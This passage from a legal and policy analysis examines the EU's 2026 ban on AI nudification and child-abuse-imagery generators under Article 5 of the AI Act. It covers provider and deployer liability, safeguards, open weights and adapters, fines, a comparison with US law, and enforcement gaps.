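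The European Union's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material comes closest to putting this view into law. Child-protection groups had already called for a global ban on undressing apps, according to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe the misuse of Grok as a test of the laws Europe already had. At the time, lawmakers were simplifying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and they put the ban in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

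### What the ban covers

The regulation adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

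Point (bb) has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can protect police work and authorised safety testing. A company testing its model for such material therefore still depends on the law of the country where it does the testing.

The ban covers supplying these systems in the EU and using them. The supplier, called the system provider, develops an AI system or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. An application builder can be a system provider even if another company trained the model. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as an advertising agency that makes pictures with a chatbot.

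The intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, according to the regulation's Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law and help courts interpret it. The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show none of these parts and no explicit activity. That excludes many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. The estimate of three million sexualised images included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, and the ban wouldn't normally cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, even if it humiliated her.

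### When a system provider breaks the ban

Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full wording of Article 5(1a), under which a system provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act judges intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a website that advertises an "undress" button clearly qualifies. An operator could avoid such words by calling the site a photo editor, but would probably still break the ban in the second way.

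That route covers systems with lawful purposes too. It applies only if the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, and users can get it without "significant technical modification". It also applies only if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

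The outcome has to be reproducible, so a one-off picture isn't enough. If a tester sends a chatbot the same plain request fifty times and gets a nude picture of a real person thirty times, the outcome is clearly reproducible. One such picture in fifty tries is harder to judge, because the law sets no minimum rate.

Under Recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. None of these is compulsory, but a company needs evidence that its safeguards work, and it can't keep relying on a filter after its competitors have adopted much better ones.

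There is some tension between the recital and the article. Suppose a company's safeguards cut the success rate of abusive requests from 60 per cent to 2 per cent. If users make a million such requests, 20,000 still succeed. The company could argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, as the recital allows, while a victim could argue that it had not reliably prevented the outcome, as the article requires. The article is the binding text, so a company would be unwise to rely only on the percentage.

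How a provider releases a system matters most after misuse is discovered. A provider that keeps "effective control", for instance by offering the system through a website, could be expected to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. When people get around safeguards, the provider has to make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. A company that published weights therefore shouldn't have to recall copies it can't reach, although it could still withdraw a faulty version from its own page and fix the problem in the next version.

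A regulator should expect more work before release from a company that can't correct its mistakes afterwards. The recital isn't explicit about this, but without that expectation a company could easily reduce its duty by publishing the model's weights.

### When a user breaks the ban

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. An agency that retouches a swimwear catalogue with a badly protected image editor does not breach Article 5, even though the editor's provider may be in breach. A deployer who produces prohibited material by accident is not in breach either. But a deployer who deliberately gets around a good safeguard to make such material is in breach, even if the system's provider has done everything required.

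Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that the ban also covers private individuals, so that making such a picture on a home computer breaks it. This is probably wrong. Point (ba) forbids "use" without specifying by whom, but Article 5(1a) of the AI Act limits this to use by a deployer. Article 3(4) excludes anyone using a system in a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph for his own purposes therefore seems to fall outside the ban.

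The exception is unlikely to cover someone who sells the pictures, since selling them is hardly a non-professional activity. It might not cover someone who posts them publicly either. In 2003 the EU's highest court ruled that publishing other people's details on an open website was not purely personal under data protection law, though courts might not read the AI Act the same way.

Alexandersson also explains that national criminal law has to deal with the rest, and gives Swedish offences such as defamation and unlawful breach of privacy as examples. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives every member state except Denmark until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes, where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it. Leaving private users to the police is sensible, because a market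 regulator is badly placed to investigate what people do at home, but in some countries nobody may be able to act until the picture spreads.

### The fines

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Slightly larger firms, which EU law calls small mid-caps, don't get this lower limit under the ban.

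A small undressing service with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000, while a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk up to €35 million. Protecting small firms from ruinous fines makes sense for an honest company whose photo-editing filter failed, but less so for one whose whole business is illegal. For companies of the second kind, an order to stop will often matter more than the fine.

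### How the European test differs from the American ones

The European intended-purpose test would cover much the same kind of company as the two grounds for liability in *Cox*, which are inducing infringement and providing a service tailored to it. Similar evidence, such as advertising, would be relevant to both.

The EU's test, based on foreseeable outcomes, is much stricter than anything in *Cox*. Substantial lawful uses protected Sony from liability, but a chatbot with millions of lawful uses still needs safeguards under the EU ban. The lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to establish liability in *Grokster*, but it can be enough in Europe if the prohibited result is foreseeable and reproducible. A company that learns of misuse and does nothing would also breach the duty to correct it, although *Cox* largely protects such a company from contributory copyright claims.

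*Cox* concerns judge-made liability for copying, while the EU ban is legislation about sexual images, so the contrast doesn't show that either approach is mistaken. Arkansas's law, which requires "reasonable safeguards" against deepfakes, is a closer American equivalent. Minnesota's ban is stricter than the European one because it makes no express allowance for good safeguards.

### Five actors under the ban

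The ban is clearest for companies that control a finished product and becomes less clear as the parts of a system pass between different people.

| Actor | Likely position | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a closed chatbot | Needs adequate safeguards and must correct misuse | How many failures are too many |
| Builder using that provider's model | Has the same duties for its own app | Whether the model's provider shares them |
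| Publisher of open weights | Has the duties if it supplies a complete system | Whether bare weights count as a system |
| Uploader of an undressing adapter | In breach if the adapter is part of a working system | Whether the file alone counts |
| Host that runs demos | The demo's author has the duties, but the host may not | Whether the host is also a system provider |

Grok, a closed chatbot, would probably have breached the ban as it worked in early January wherever its images exposed intimate parts, because users needed no technical skill and the safeguards were plainly weak. It is less certain whether other closed chatbots would breach it. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but that users can get around these blocks. That doesn't by itself put either company in breach. A regulator would need to know how easily users can get around the blocks,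 how often they succeed, and what the companies did once they found out.

A builder, such as a small firm that offers a photo editor under its own name, supplies an AI system, so it needs adequate safeguards even if the pictures come from somebody else's model. It can rely on the model provider's filters, but should test whether they work in its own app.

The model provider's duty is less clear. The AI Act treats models as components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own", so a company that sells access through an API could argue that it supplies only a model and that the builder supplies the system. But a model running behind filters, account controls and abuse monitoring is arguably already a system. Treating it as one would be better policy, because in the earlier invented example one shared filter cost a third as much as forty separate ones. If courts decide that the company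 supplies only a model, builders could still demand good filters in their contracts, but a two-person firm has little bargaining power.

The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't shield publishers of open weights from Article 5's prohibitions, as Alexandersson points out. They can still argue that a file of weights is not a system. This argument is strongest for a publisher who uploads only the weights, and weaker for a company that also supplies filters and a ready-made program for running the model. The law may therefore cover a company that adds safeguards but not a publisher who adds none, which can't be what lawmakers wanted.

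If the release does count as a system, much depends on the term "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Weeks of skilled retraining would surely qualify, while deleting the line of code that switches on a filter surely wouldn't. Downloading a ready-made adapter in two minutes is harder to classify, because the user has done almost nothing but somebody else has done the technical work.

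It seems fairest to ask how much effort an ordinary user would need to get prohibited content from the model, and then to judge the publisher by its precautions. The tests of tamper resistance could provide evidence of both. Under this approach, the publisher wouldn't be in breach just because an undressing adapter exists, but it might be if it hadn't checked whether a safeguard survives an hour of fine-tuning.

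**The uploader of an adapter.** An adapter advertised for undressing women has a clear purpose. Köver reports that a person who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. That fits someone who offers a working undressing app based on the altered model, but an adapter uploaded alone does nothing until someone loads it into a model. The argument about bare weights therefore applies to it even more strongly. Alexandersson writes that sharing such files is illegal, but accepts that the ban may not cover distributing weights in the same way as a finished system.

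A separate law may help with adapters for child sexual abuse material. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed to update the EU's criminal rules on child abuse. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, reports that the new rules would cover AI systems designed or adapted to produce such material. The rules still needed formal adoption, and national legislatures would then have to put them into effect. The word "system" could cause the same difficulty unless those legislatures write more specific offences, as Britain did when it covered anything made or adapted for this use.

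A demo hosted on Hugging Face Spaces that lets visitors edit photographs is clearly an AI system, because it has a model, an interface and a purpose. Its author is probably the system provider. Image editors like the seven that undressed a woman after one plain request would struggle to comply with the ban unless their authors added safeguards.

The ban may not apply to Hugging Face itself. Article 5 forbids "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which in the AI Act roughly mean supplying a system for the first time. A company that passes on somebody else's system is a distributor, and the new ban has no rule for distributors. Hugging Face would have a weaker argument for a demo that it built or offered under its own name. Exempting the host is hard to defend if duties should fall on whoever has control, because the host runs the computers and can switch the demo off. Hugging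 Face would still risk liability under the Digital Services Act if it knew a demo was illegal and left it running.

### Fine-tuning and copyright

A different set of European rules applies to general-purpose models themselves, including duties on documentation and copyright. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new model, and takes on these duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the modifier uses a standard one instead, which is 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²² calculations.

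Training an adapter takes far less computation than this threshold. Training one for 15 minutes on a graphics card that performs 100 trillion calculations a second takes 9 × 10¹⁶ calculations, about 1/370,000 of the threshold. Even above the threshold, the duties cover only the modification, so a fine-tuner wouldn't have to document how the original company trained its model.

The threshold suits documentation duties, since it would be unreasonable to demand a copyright policy from everyone who makes an adapter. It would be a poor test of danger, because a few minutes of training can turn a harmless model into one that generates nude images of a particular person. However, the threshold doesn't determine who breaks the ban on sexual images, so a person whose fine-tuning falls far below it can still be the provider of a prohibited system.

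The ban doesn't cover copyright infringement. Instead, the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Providers that sign it commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures to stop their models reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the provider puts the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. Providers also give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

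The code is fairly narrow. It concerns training content, so it doesn't commit providers to stopping a user from uploading a picture of a superhero and altering it. Companies can also decline to sign. In 2025 Meta did so, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Union's 2026 regulation states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

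But the code does apply directly to models. A signatory that publishes bare weights has promised to reduce the risk that its model reproduces song lyrics, while the binding ban on far more harmful sexual images may not cover those weights. Lawmakers could fix this inconsistency by making the duty to have reasonable safeguards also apply to releasing a general-purpose model.

### Is the standard too vague, and is the ban too narrow?

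Companies could fairly complain that words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" give them little idea of what to build. The Commission published draft guidelines only on 2 December, the day the ban began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply without final guidelines for at least the first few weeks.

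Supporters can reply that the law was even less clear before. Euronews (2026) describes a mixture of rules on privacy, data protection, image rights and platforms, none of which specifically prohibited these tools. It quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, on the "big lack of legal certainty until now". A fixed list of filters would also soon go out of date.

The vagueness seems tolerable for closed chatbots, because a regulator can send the same requests to five competing products, using photographs of people who have agreed to the test, and see which one does much worse. The vagueness is more troubling for open-weight models. Few developers publish tests of how well their safeguards survive tampering, so the state of the art is hard to identify.

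Alexandersson worries that companies will block too much, because a model can hardly verify consent and the fines are very large. Recital 12 partly addresses this concern. Systems built for intimate images are expected to provide a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, so a specialised service could still make a nude portrait of a woman at her own request. A general chatbot can refuse nudes of identifiable people, though it would then also refuse some lawful requests.

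Alexandersson also fears that governments will later use the same controls against other content, and objects that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people distribute. According to the recital, the ban is not meant to stop companies developing the technical capability. They can still offer a capable image model if it has adequate safeguards. Extending the ban to political satire, for example, would take another law, so lawmakers could still do it, but they would have to do it in public.

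The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported a ban while it was being negotiated and asked, in *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), for careful drafting that would spare legitimate uses. The final text does this quite well. Recital 12 protects medical images and virtual clothes fitting, subject to consent where intimate parts are visible, and Article 5(1b) excludes edits that don't increase exposure, such as changing the background of an existing nude.

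Other critics want a wider ban. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. They found live manipulated images of only eight members. Another group of 22, which may include some of those eight, appeared on "gateway" pages that put links to AI tools beside the politician's biography or portrait.

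A gateway page makes no image and may supply no AI system, so its owner can probably stay outside the ban while sending visitors to an undressing app. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want duties for app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars, and they want search engines to drop a site automatically once authorities have seized it. The gateway proposal is persuasive because a page that advertises an undressing tool next to a named woman has no plausible innocent purpose. Duties on payment firms and registrars need more care, because these companies see much less of what their customers do.

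### Who enforces the ban

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. Under recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office generally has exclusive power over a system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is built into a very large platform or search engine. Grok on X meets both conditions, and ChatGPT meets the first. Köver understates the office's role by describing it as the coordinator and the national authorities as the enforcers.

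National authorities deal with most of the rest, including apps built on somebody else's model. In Germany the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts, according to Köver. The division makes sense for large chatbots, since 27 authorities shouldn't all investigate the same model. But enforcement against small undressing services, which often use other people's models, depends on the responsible national authority, and not all of these authorities were ready.

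The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and that the Commission can start legal proceedings against those that didn't. By 17 June 2026, the status of these appointments was clear in nine countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute.

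Naming an authority isn't always enough to make the ban enforceable. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes a Luxembourg regulator, Berdaï, who said that "until national laws are voted, we are not competent to enforce the AI Act". Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed such laws, though others may have since. As INHOPE notes, the ban applies in every member state even without a national law, so a company that violates it in a country with no working regulator is still breaking the law, though it may not have much to fear from that country's authorities.

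The AI Office could also be slow. If a national authority asks it to act against a system under its supervision, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, whereas Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Recital 29 calls for the office to have enough money and staff to act within a reasonable time, but a recital doesn't guarantee either.

The Commission has answered such doubts by saying that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. A court case could help a woman who knows which app made the picture, particularly in a country whose regulator can't yet act. It would help much less if she had only the picture, because she would first have to find out which system produced it.
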